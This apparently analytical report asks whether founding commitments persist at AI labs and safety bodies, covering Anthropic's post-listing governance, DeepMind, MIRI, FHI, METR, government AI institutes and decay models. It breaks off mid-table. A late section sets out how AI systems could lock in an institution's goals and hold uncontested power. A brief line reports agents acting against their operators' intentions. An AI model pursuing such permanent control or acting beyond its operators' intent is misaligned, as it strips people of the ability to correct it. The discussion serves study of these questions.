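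According to the same lawyers at the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a large enough majority of stockholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without knowing that threshold. As late as October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such override in the company's charter and supposed that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

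Investors take a different view of the clause that lets a supermajority of them dismiss Anthropic's trustees. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) examines how the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's fared as a subsidiary of a larger company, under an arrangement that let guardians overrule investors to protect its social mission. The paper calls the arrangement a "spectacular failure" that harmed investors and worked against the mission. On this view, Anthropic was prudent to include the clause. The comparison is imperfect, since Ben & Jerry's guardians never had to decide whether a product was too dangerous to sell, but it shows that guardians can fail for reasons other than a lack of power.

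### Who controls Anthropic after the listing?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | 49.9% of general votes, however many shares exist |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
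| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The general vote elects the other three directors. Since the founders' share carries 50.1 percent of that vote, they can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. They can also defeat any proposal that needs a majority of the general vote, such as a merger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would not reduce this power. But if a majority of the seven founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among the public's shares.

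The trust has four of the board's seven seats, but it can't fill all four freely. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust names someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the question to a vote of employees. The trust and the founders can therefore each be sure of three seats, and employees can decide the seventh in a dispute.

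KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put one of its founders, president Daniela Amodei, on that committee. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose.

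The founders' share is new. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes when The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the plan in August 2026. Before the listing, according to loops, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected one. The listing thus put the investors' seat under the founders' control. If the founders' share is still in force in 2040, a researcher might mistake it for a feature of the founding, although it appeared almost six years later.

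Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Their share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Shortly before that point, two people could control more than half of the general votes, if a bare majority of the remaining founders is always enough. The founders may also name successors in a confidential ranked list, which could extend their influence. After the share lapses, the board will split into three groups, with one group up for election each year, so that no outsider can replace most of the board at once. The trust's share does not expire, and existing trustees choose new ones. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share lapses, but he thinks its members are better suited to general corporate governance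 than to judging AI safety.

### The listing as a sensitive period

The listing could leave a second imprint on Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the company's share of the proceeds at about $117 billion, including a private sale to business partners and after costs.

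The voting rules should keep the new owners from changing much directly, so their influence is more likely to come through money. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The suppliers that bought nonvoting shares have other contractual rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw on their financing. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. Employees also matter, because many own stock and may have to decide a disputed board seat.

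Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on this structure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests testing it by checking whether the people who can pause a release still do so after the company misses a revenue target. Those people may be hard to identify. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

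Anthropic changed one early commitment before it listed. Its 2023 safety policy implied that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the filing and accuses the company of playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Researchers studying the listing's effects should treat this revision as part of the baseline.

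### DeepMind's conditions of sale

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold the company to Google in January 2014. Hassabis later said the terms barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and reports at the time described an ethics board. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that the agreement would also have given this board control of any AGI DeepMind built. Google has never published the terms or named the board's members, so outsiders can't check what Google agreed to or whether the board had any effect.

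The founders then spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure for DeepMind. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks without granting one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind, put Hassabis in charge and assigned the new group to build its Gemini models.

Google adopted its own ban on AI for weapons in 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract. About 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 objecting to Google's military contracts, so the founders' condition still mattered to at least some staff ten years after the sale. Google dropped its ban in February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and a Google colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. That December, the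 Pentagon put Gemini on a platform for its staff.

DeepMind's interest in science has lasted better. Its founders wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. They began with games, and the company later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. However, Hassabis has been in charge throughout, and this work has brought Google prestige with little harm to its business, whereas the ban on military use would have lost it customers.

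### Founding, founders or competition?

The commitments that lasted best at these labs were those that outsiders could enforce or that ruled out very little. Two attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, and Anthropic's charter protects the trust's seats. Both companies kept a public purpose so broad that it can justify almost any strategy. Promises that depended on managers' continued agreement, such as openness or a pause in training, mostly did not last. But the table has only nine rows, and legal arrangements are much easier to follow from outside than habits.

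Founders have not reliably kept their own commitments. Altman led the restructuring of OpenAI, Anthropic's founders were in charge when it weakened its promise to pause, and Hassabis publicly defended Google's new principles. This fits the finding that start-ups change less after a founder dies. But founders can also keep a commitment that others would drop, so nobody can yet tell which of the surviving commitments are imprints. J. Edgar Hoover's long rule over the FBI posed the same problem.

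Competition explains the changes the labs share. OpenAI and DeepMind began with different owners and different promises, but both now publish less about their best work, and all three companies have sold their technology to the US military. When organizations that began differently change in the same way, their current environment is a more likely cause than their founding.

The labs haven't fully converged. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled it a supply chain risk. At about the same time, OpenAI signed an agreement with the department that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic lost business by refusing, so competition can't easily explain its decision. The values of the group that left OpenAI might explain it, but most of that group still runs Anthropic and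 could have made the same decision even if their values had left no imprint on the organization.

Survivorship bias may also make strict founding commitments look more fragile here than they are. These labs are prominent because they raised enormous sums, and a lab that refused investors or published everything would have found that harder.

Anthropic's charter will eventually provide a better test than any of these comparisons. When the founders' share lapses, researchers will be able to see which of its 2026 commitments Anthropic keeps. They will have to account for the trust, which will gain influence at the same time and whose first members the founders helped choose.

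## What has lasted from the founding of AI safety organizations?

The oldest organization devoted to the dangers of AI began by trying to speed AI up. In July 2000, the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The history on MIRI's website gives its first goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". An essay from the time supports this account. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists "The Plan to Singularity", which Yudkowsky published in January 2000.

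By 2003 Yudkowsky had realized that an AI smarter than people would not automatically share human values, and MIRI turned to that problem, now known as alignment. It is hard to say whether this second goal replaced MIRI's founding imprint or should count as the imprint itself, since the organization was only three years old.

MIRI has kept the second goal for more than twenty years but has changed its methods several times. At first it mostly tried to interest people in the subject, through Yudkowsky's blog posts and an annual conference. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this research would produce results in time, and MIRI now campaigns for a halt to AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* still gives its mission as developing "formal tools" for designing safer AI, which describes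 MIRI's work in 2015 much better than its work today. The same page lists more than $14.7 million in funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy as of July 2022.

Yudkowsky led the reversal of MIRI's original goal. He is still at MIRI and co-wrote its 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so nobody can tell whether the second goal would last if he left.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

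The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. The institute closed in April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) quotes the aims on FHI's website at eight dates, which makes its goals unusually easy to follow. In 2005 it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". In 2020 it was still working on "big picture questions for human civilisation".

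The institute's aim was so broad that it ruled out very little, and its research changed. The institute first concentrated on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Then a chapter on AI in a book Bostrom was planning grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI became the institute's main subject.

The institute also outgrew its first funders. Between 2005 and 2016 it received roughly £4 million from Martin's school at Oxford, the insurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy then made two grants worth £14.9 million. The staff grew from Bostrom and three salaried researchers to about 40 people.

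The working habits of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) changed much less. Bostrom wanted to protect researchers from ordinary academic duties, so the institute had little hierarchy, few planning meetings and little interest in university politics. Sandberg, who worked there almost from the start, admits that such an informal structure cannot last beyond a certain size and that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace it. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI became larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, and that the two fell out over paperwork, hiring and what counted as good work. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, which left much of the Open Philanthropy money unspent.

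Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the Future of Humanity Institute's program for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Both are common complaints about founders. Senior staff later discussed leaving Bostrom in charge of research and hiring a chief executive, but this never happened.

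A habit that worked when FHI had four people may therefore have contributed to its closure after it had grown to forty. But this account comes almost entirely from people who worked at FHI. Oxford gave Ough only a brief general statement, and the head of the faculty declined to comment. Several former staff instead blame a change of faculty leadership in 2018. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough calls it "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand, which suggests that FHI's habits did contribute to its closure.

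FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Like the founders of many spin-offs, its members kept their subject and left behind what had frustrated them, the faculty's rules. FHI's contracts were also short, and Sandberg estimates that about 30 percent of recruits were offered an extension when their first one ended, so most had to find work elsewhere. He considers FHI very successful at producing successors, but says many of them are unlike it or have different goals.

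The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out in its closing statement that AI labs and government agencies now pursue topics that once had trouble finding a place in a single philosophy department. Some of these labs and agencies would surely have taken up the topics anyway once AI improved.

### METR moves into the labs

METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, began as a team inside another nonprofit. According to a copy of its Wikipedia article on PrivacyTools, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start the team at the Alignment Research Center, which belonged to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. The team became independent in December 2023. That month METR was also asking the public for difficult tasks to try on AI agents, and it is still best known for testing agents on long tasks.

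Some of its early advice has lasted less well. In September 2023 the team recommended "responsible scaling policies", in which a lab commits in advance to the safeguards that more capable models will need. Anthropic adopted one in 2023 and has since weakened it.

METR's position relative to AI companies has changed more than its method. It used to test models from outside, with whatever access a company allowed. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto the reports. According to Korbak and colleagues, the fired safety researchers, OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September to give outside evaluators similar access.

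Staff who work inside a lab can see much more than outsiders, but they may pick up the lab's norms, as newcomers usually do. METR has some protection against this because it has relied on donations and, at least until 2025, took no payment from AI companies. The arrangement to work inside a lab is only a few weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of any effect on METR's judgment.

### Two government institutes

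Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and both removed the word "safety" from the name in 2025.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
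| Power to make companies share models | None | None |
| Founding statute | None | None |

When the British government renamed its AI safety institute, it told the institute to concentrate on security threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. The US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to work closely with industry, test foreign models and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies.

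The everyday work changed less than this suggests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the American center kept testing and studying advanced models, as it had under President Biden.

The bigger upheaval came in 2026. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the center's parent agency has filled in since. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

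The British institute has kept more of its original role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Other countries' institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, so its methods can spread without its staff. It now tests AI agents too. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute was among the organizations whose agents had done things their operators did not intend.

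Neither institute has a statute, so the law cannot explain why the British one has been so much steadier than the American one. Money may be part of the reason, since Transformer puts the British institute's budget at almost six times the American one's, counting half of the loan, and its staff at more than three times the size. Politics matters at least as much. The British institute has kept its role through a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, while the Trump administration's dislike of Anthropic contributed to Burns losing his job.

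The British institute is still vulnerable because it depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

The United States may establish the center in law. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records that a House committee approved a bill to do so on June 25, but it records no vote by the full House. The bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million and limit how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. According to Roll Call (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte proposed removing this limit, then withdrew the proposal, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right number of experts or the right budget. If the limit becomes law, a guess made in 2026 could constrain the center for decades, much as the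 compromises of 1970 still constrain the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out which ways of helping others do the most good. It took shape in Oxford around 2009, largely through the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. It first focused on poverty in developing countries, and Ord co-founded a charity whose members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income.

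In an early paper, Ord argued that some health programs in poor countries do so much more good per dollar than others that a careless choice could waste 99 percent of the possible benefit. The same reasoning can lead well away from poverty, because if the future could hold an enormous number of people, even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction might do more good than the best health program. Ord later joined FHI, where Bostrom had already made a similar argument about the far future, and in 2020 published a book on threats to humanity's survival. Many effective altruists made the same shift, so the movement kept its founders' way of arguing while its main goal changed.

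The survey data fit this account. The research group Rethink Priorities regularly surveys people who consider themselves effective altruists. In 2019 global poverty was still the most popular single cause, but its share had been falling for several years while support for work on AI had grown. Many respondents had changed priorities since joining, most often from poverty toward the long-term future. Turnover, which explained much of the change in the Columbus women's movement, therefore cannot fully explain this one. But the survey is voluntary, and people who left the movement because of its new priorities are the least likely to answer it.

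The movement's funding also changed, from donations out of ordinary incomes to dependence on a few very rich donors. One was the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed in fraud in 2022. Large donors who cared about AI could have shifted the movement toward it even if nobody had found the argument convincing, and the survey cannot separate the influence of the money from that of the argument.

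Insiders and critics disagree about what else the early figures left behind. Cotton-Barratt shared his resignation letter with colleagues, which Bostrom thought had set FHI back by about a year. Bostrom blamed effective altruism's culture of extreme openness for the decision. The critic Émile Torres argues that eugenics lies behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres and others cite a racist email that Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996. Bostrom has repudiated the email, and Oxford concluded in 2023 that he did not hold racist views. Showing that people who joined a movement more than a decade later took up the same ideas would require evidence of what he taught them, which the email does not provide.

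### The same people in different places

People move often between these nonprofits, the government institutes and the labs.

| Person | Career |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center, then head of AI safety at the US institute, then the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Jade Leung | FHI's governance team, then OpenAI, then the UK institute |
| Jan Leike | FHI, then head of alignment at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
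| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI as an intern, then the UK institute, then OpenAI again |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research from its founding, then OpenAI |

Some of them have considerable influence. Leung was the British institute's chief technology officer and advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

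Nobody seems to have measured how common such moves are. These five people are easy to trace because they reached senior posts or made the news. A researcher would need full staff lists to find out how many of their colleagues went back to universities or left the field.

It is even less clear whether they took norms with them. Staff pages, grant records and old websites can show who worked where, who provided the money and what each organization said it was for, but the claims about culture come from memory. One former member told Sandberg that FHI's intellectual culture had spread through the networks around effective altruism, and Korbak and colleagues' claims about OpenAI's early norms also rely on memory. Both may be right, but people who value a norm are not neutral about where it came from.

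A shared funder could also make these organizations alike. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported both MIRI and FHI and is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that compared the two government institutes. Organizations that apply to the same foundation have reason to describe their work in similar terms, whoever founded them. A researcher could test this by comparing former FHI staff with people who had the same funder but never worked at FHI.

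## Is shaping young AI institutions a good way to influence the long-term future?

A person who helps draft an AI lab's charter, or who joins a government institute in its third year, may hope to affect events long after retiring. The case for that hope has four premises:

1. Institutions are easier to change when they are young.
2. What people settle in those years lasts.
3. Some of the AI institutions that are young now will matter greatly.
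4. People can tell in advance which features are good.

The best-known version of this idea comes from William MacAskill, who applied it to society as a whole in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compared history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser quotes MacAskill's phrase for this pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity". Schliesser considers the pattern contentious, along with the claims that society is fairly malleable now and that people can shape its future values. MacAskill's main fear is value lock-in, which the economist Robin Hanson describes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* as the point when the values that control actions stop changing.

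In *Will MacAskill*, an interview by Patel, MacAskill extended the idea to single institutions, which have a moment of plasticity as they form. One of his examples is the US Constitution, which delegates wrote in about four months in 1787. It had eleven amendments by 1795 but has gained only one since 1971.

### The sum of a fading influence

Suppose a reform improves an institution by a certain amount in its first year, and the improvement then fades at a rate *r* a year. Adding up all the years gives

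1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … = 1/*r*

so the total effect equals 1/*r* years at full strength. That is 20 years if the improvement fades by 5 percent a year, and 100 years if it fades by 1 percent. Half of the total arrives within one half-life.

If a fraction *F* of the improvement (the floor) never fades, the total keeps growing, and over a long period of *T* years it comes to about *F* × *T* + (1 − *F*)/*r*. The table gives totals as the equivalent number of years at full strength.

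| Yearly fading | Floor | Total after 100 years | Total after 10,000 years | Total after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | None | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001% | None | 100 | 9,500 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 1% | 21 | 120 | 10,020 |

Early influence on an institution reaches the far future only if it fades very slowly or levels off above zero. A lasting 1 percent of the original influence would be too small for any study of companies to detect, but over a million years it would add up to about 500 times as much as the part that fades.

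Even a founding feature that never fades within an organization disappears when the organization does, unless a successor copies it. About 2.5 percent of surviving New Deal agencies ended each year, so such a feature would last only 40 years on average. MacAskill told Patel that the 200 biggest corporations have a half-life of only ten years, which would give the feature an average of about 15 years. He contrasted them with Oxford and Cambridge, which are about 800 years old, but these are among the universities that survived.

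### Events that cancel an improvement

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a similar sum to model attempts to improve the far future. In the model, someone moves the world into a better state and hopes it stays there. Events that cancel the difference then occur at a rate *r*. Some destroy the improvement, while others would have brought it about anyway. His main example is human survival, but he notes that the model also fits efforts to improve political institutions.

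For an AI lab's safety board, a canceling event could be a takeover that abolishes the board or a law that requires every lab to have one. If a lab with a board has a 2 percent chance of losing it each year, and a lab without one has a 3 percent chance of getting one, the two rates add up to 5 percent, and the reformers' influence lasts 20 years on average. Even if nobody could abolish the board, the average would be only 33 years, because most labs would eventually have acquired one anyway. The four premises omit the condition that the institution would have stayed worse without the reform.

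In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, humanity stays on Earth and its population doesn't grow. The expected value of an intervention is then approximately

*p* × *v* / *r*

where *p* is the increase in the probability of reaching the better state and *v* is what a year in that state is worth. Tarsney compares $1 million spent on preventing human extinction with $1 million spent on health programs in poor countries, which he credits with 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately uses pessimistic figures, with *p* at 2 in 100 trillion and *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life. Preventing extinction then wins only if canceling events happen less than about once in 83 million years. With *p* at 1 in 10 billion and *v* a hundred times larger, it wins if they happen less than about once in 170 years. If people settle other stars, the pessimistic value of *p* is enough as long as the events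 happen less than about once in 7,400 years.

Those thresholds are for survival. Institutional reforms face a further difficulty, because Tarsney's far future begins 1,000 years from now and *p* measures only the effect that remains by then. A charter provision that weakened by 1 percent a year would have about one part in 23,000 of its original strength left after 1,000 years.

Uncertainty about *r* can restore the case. Someone might be 99 percent sure that an improvement fades by 5 percent a year, but see a 1 percent chance that it fades by only one part in a million a year. The improvement's expected total is then about 10,020 years, nearly all of it from the 1 percent chance. If that chance is instead one in a million, the expected total falls to 21 years. Tarsney finds that allowing for uncertainty makes the case for working on the far future much more robust, but that the case may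 then depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. Many people would refuse to base their choices on such probabilities.

### Are young institutions really easier to shape?

How rigid an institution becomes depends on more than its age, and founders have some control over it. Harvard Gazette's *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026) points out that the US Constitution has one of the lowest amendment rates in the world, while Americans have often revised or even replaced their state constitutions. Americans live under both, but the federal document is harder to change, largely because its framers required three-quarters of the states to approve each amendment.

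A young institution is also easier for opponents to change, as the first supporters of the American AI safety institute saw under a new administration. The best time to influence an institution is just before its rules become hard to change, but people may recognize that moment only afterwards.

There is good evidence that companies' early features last for about a decade, but much weaker evidence that they last longer. Laws can last longer. In American states, narrowly passing a referendum rather than narrowly losing it makes a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. The effect seems to level off rather than steadily decline, though a century is still short by Tarsney's standards.

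AI institutions as a group are more likely to matter than any particular one, so a reformer has to guess which lab or agency will have influence when important decisions are made. If an institution has a 10 percent chance of having that influence in ten years, and a reform fades by 5 percent a year, the reform's expected strength then is about 6 percent of its initial strength. The reform could still be worth a great deal if the decisions are important enough.

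### Mistaken founders and changed purposes

The early record of AI organizations gives reason to doubt that people can tell which features are good. If MIRI's founders had written their first goal, to speed up AI, into an unchangeable charter, they would soon have regretted it. Holding OpenAI to its early promise of openness might also have done harm, if its later fears of misuse were justified.

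MacAskill gave Patel the older example of John Stuart Mill, who worried, like other early utilitarians, that Britain would run out of coal and leave later generations poor. They badly underestimated the world's reserves and people's ability to find other fuels. But Mill also campaigned in Parliament for women's right to vote, and that cause has held up well. MacAskill takes this as a hint that improving values is a safer way to help the future than managing a particular resource. This is only one man's record, though, and MacAskill judges it by values that Mill's side helped to spread.

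Reformers who build up an agency's abilities cannot choose who will later direct them, so even a good ability can be put to a new use. The American institute began testing models to make AI safer, and the Trump administration then had it use the same skill on foreign competitors' models.

A crisis can also amount to a second founding. After a serious AI accident or in a war, a government might take over the labs and discard their charters. The habits of skilled staff may survive a crisis better than formal rules do, at least when those habits are useful to the new owners. At Carl Zeiss in Jena, for example, the design offices outlasted Abbe's statutes.

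### Leaving successors room to correct mistakes

People who run an AI institution in 2060 will know things that nobody knows now, and a rigid rule could stop them from acting on that knowledge. MacAskill largely accepts this point. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads him as wanting to leave later generations free to make their own choices.

Founders can try to preserve the ability to change course rather than lock in a particular policy. *The Philosophy of Amendment* opens with a declaration that James Madison proposed adding to the Constitution's preamble in 1789. It affirmed the people's right to change their government "whenever it be found adverse or inadequate" to its purposes. Congress left the declaration out, but the Constitution already had an amendment procedure.

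Founders can also state a goal broadly. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to pay out after 100 and 200 years, but he restricted the money to helping craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. MacAskill thinks a gift for the general prosperity of the two cities would probably have done more good. Patel objected that a broad goal also lets malicious or unimaginative successors do things the founder would have hated. MacAskill replied that he expects people in the future to be smarter and more capable. But he also told Patel that exceptional foundations tend to become more ordinary as new people replace the original staff. An institution's later leaders may therefore be worse than its first, even if people become wiser on average.

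Whether founders should make a rule permanent depends partly on how often their successors would repeal good rules. Suppose a founding rule has a 70 percent chance of being good, worth +1 a year, and a 30 percent chance of being bad, worth −1. If nobody can ever repeal it, its expected value is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 a year. If successors can review it once, soon after the founding, and they repeal 90 percent of bad rules and 20 percent of good ones, the expected value rises to 0.53. But if they repeal half of the good ones, it falls to 0.32. In this example, with 90 percent of bad rules still repealed, allowing the review is better than making the rule permanent as long as successors repeal fewer than about 39 percent of good rules.

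Incentives might improve those odds. MacAskill described an assembly of randomly chosen citizens who would represent future generations. Thirty years later, a panel would judge the assembly's decisions, and the members' pensions could depend on the verdict. A second panel would judge the first after another 30 years. He doubts that this would work in practice, partly because interest groups could capture a body whose constituents do not yet exist, but he would like a country to try it.

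### Could AI remove the causes of decay?

Staff turnover, forgetting and competition wear down most founding features, but advanced AI might change all three. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill uses this possibility to answer the objection that most influence fades over time. (He calls an outcome "path-dependent" if things could easily have gone another way, whether or not feedback magnified a small event.) He argues that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves wildly before it settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, cannot fix the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes, but AI could remove these limits.

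MacAskill adds that many people who raise the objection already reject it in one case. They want to prevent AI from taking over, even though an AI that displaced humanity would probably build a civilization of its own. If they think that outcome would be worse in the long run, they accept that events in this century can affect how good a distant civilization is, not just whether one exists.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the detailed argument in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), starting with how an institution could preserve its goals. Later readers of a written constitution must guess what its drafters would have thought about new cases, but an institution could store its goals in an AI that understands them and can answer questions. Keeping several copies protects the stored data against errors. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance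 of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

AI systems could then do all the institution's work, so it would not need to recruit people who share its goals. These systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version to settle hard cases, and having versions that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. Restarting the original version would be like asking an organization's founders to decide a hard case knowing its facts but remembering nothing else since the founding.

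Such an institution would also need to fend off rivals. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could watch for threats and keep spare copies of everything around the world. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, setting aside alien civilizations.

Their conclusion rests on several large assumptions. AI must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Designers must be able to give it the goals they intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, although the institution could use slow and expensive methods if it had no competitors. Someone must also hold overwhelming power and want to lock in how the future goes. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in would be feasible and barely discuss how likely it is. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden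 Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, names lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Protection against changing values looks weaker than protection against damaged data. Copying works when the copies' errors are independent, but an argument that persuades one copy of an AI will probably persuade the others. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the copies different summaries of the same case. They add that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider troubling arguments, or even stop philosophical and technological progress. That might keep its values stable, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them.

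Death may also matter less than the argument suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. AI staff do not automatically bring stability, either. Labs now replace their models far more often than most companies replace employees, so an organization that relied on the latest model could have faster turnover than it has today. To keep the organization stable, someone would have to decide to leave the old version in charge.

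MacAskill argues that a group would not need all of this technology at the start. It could use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The idea works only if each step is safer than the last. If every step has a 10 percent chance of failure, the group has a 35 percent chance of completing ten steps and no chance of lasting forever. If the first step has a 10 percent chance of failure and the risk halves each time, the group has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

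The founders of a young institution would then need their influence to last only until someone locked in the rules in force at the time, not for a million years. If it decayed by 5 percent a year, 60 percent would remain after ten years and 8 percent after fifty. MacAskill suggests that America's founders could turn out to have had this kind of influence, if the United States leads in AI and liberal ideas descended from the Constitution shape permanent institutions.

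In 2022 MacAskill told Patel that there was perhaps a 10 percent chance of such control arriving this century. Even a much smaller chance would outweigh everything else in the sum. Without lock-in, shaping a young AI institution is a reasonable way to influence the next decade or two, but evidence from other organizations gives little reason to expect the influence to last longer.

### Which levers last longest?

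In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill acknowledges that the case for such work "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, and he presents his own suggestions only as potential actions. The main ways to shape AI institutions are through laws, charters, ownership, hiring and published norms. The durations in this table are rough judgments based on the history of other organizations and the labs' short record.

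| Lever | What keeps it in place | What removes it | Likely durability |
|---|---|---|---|
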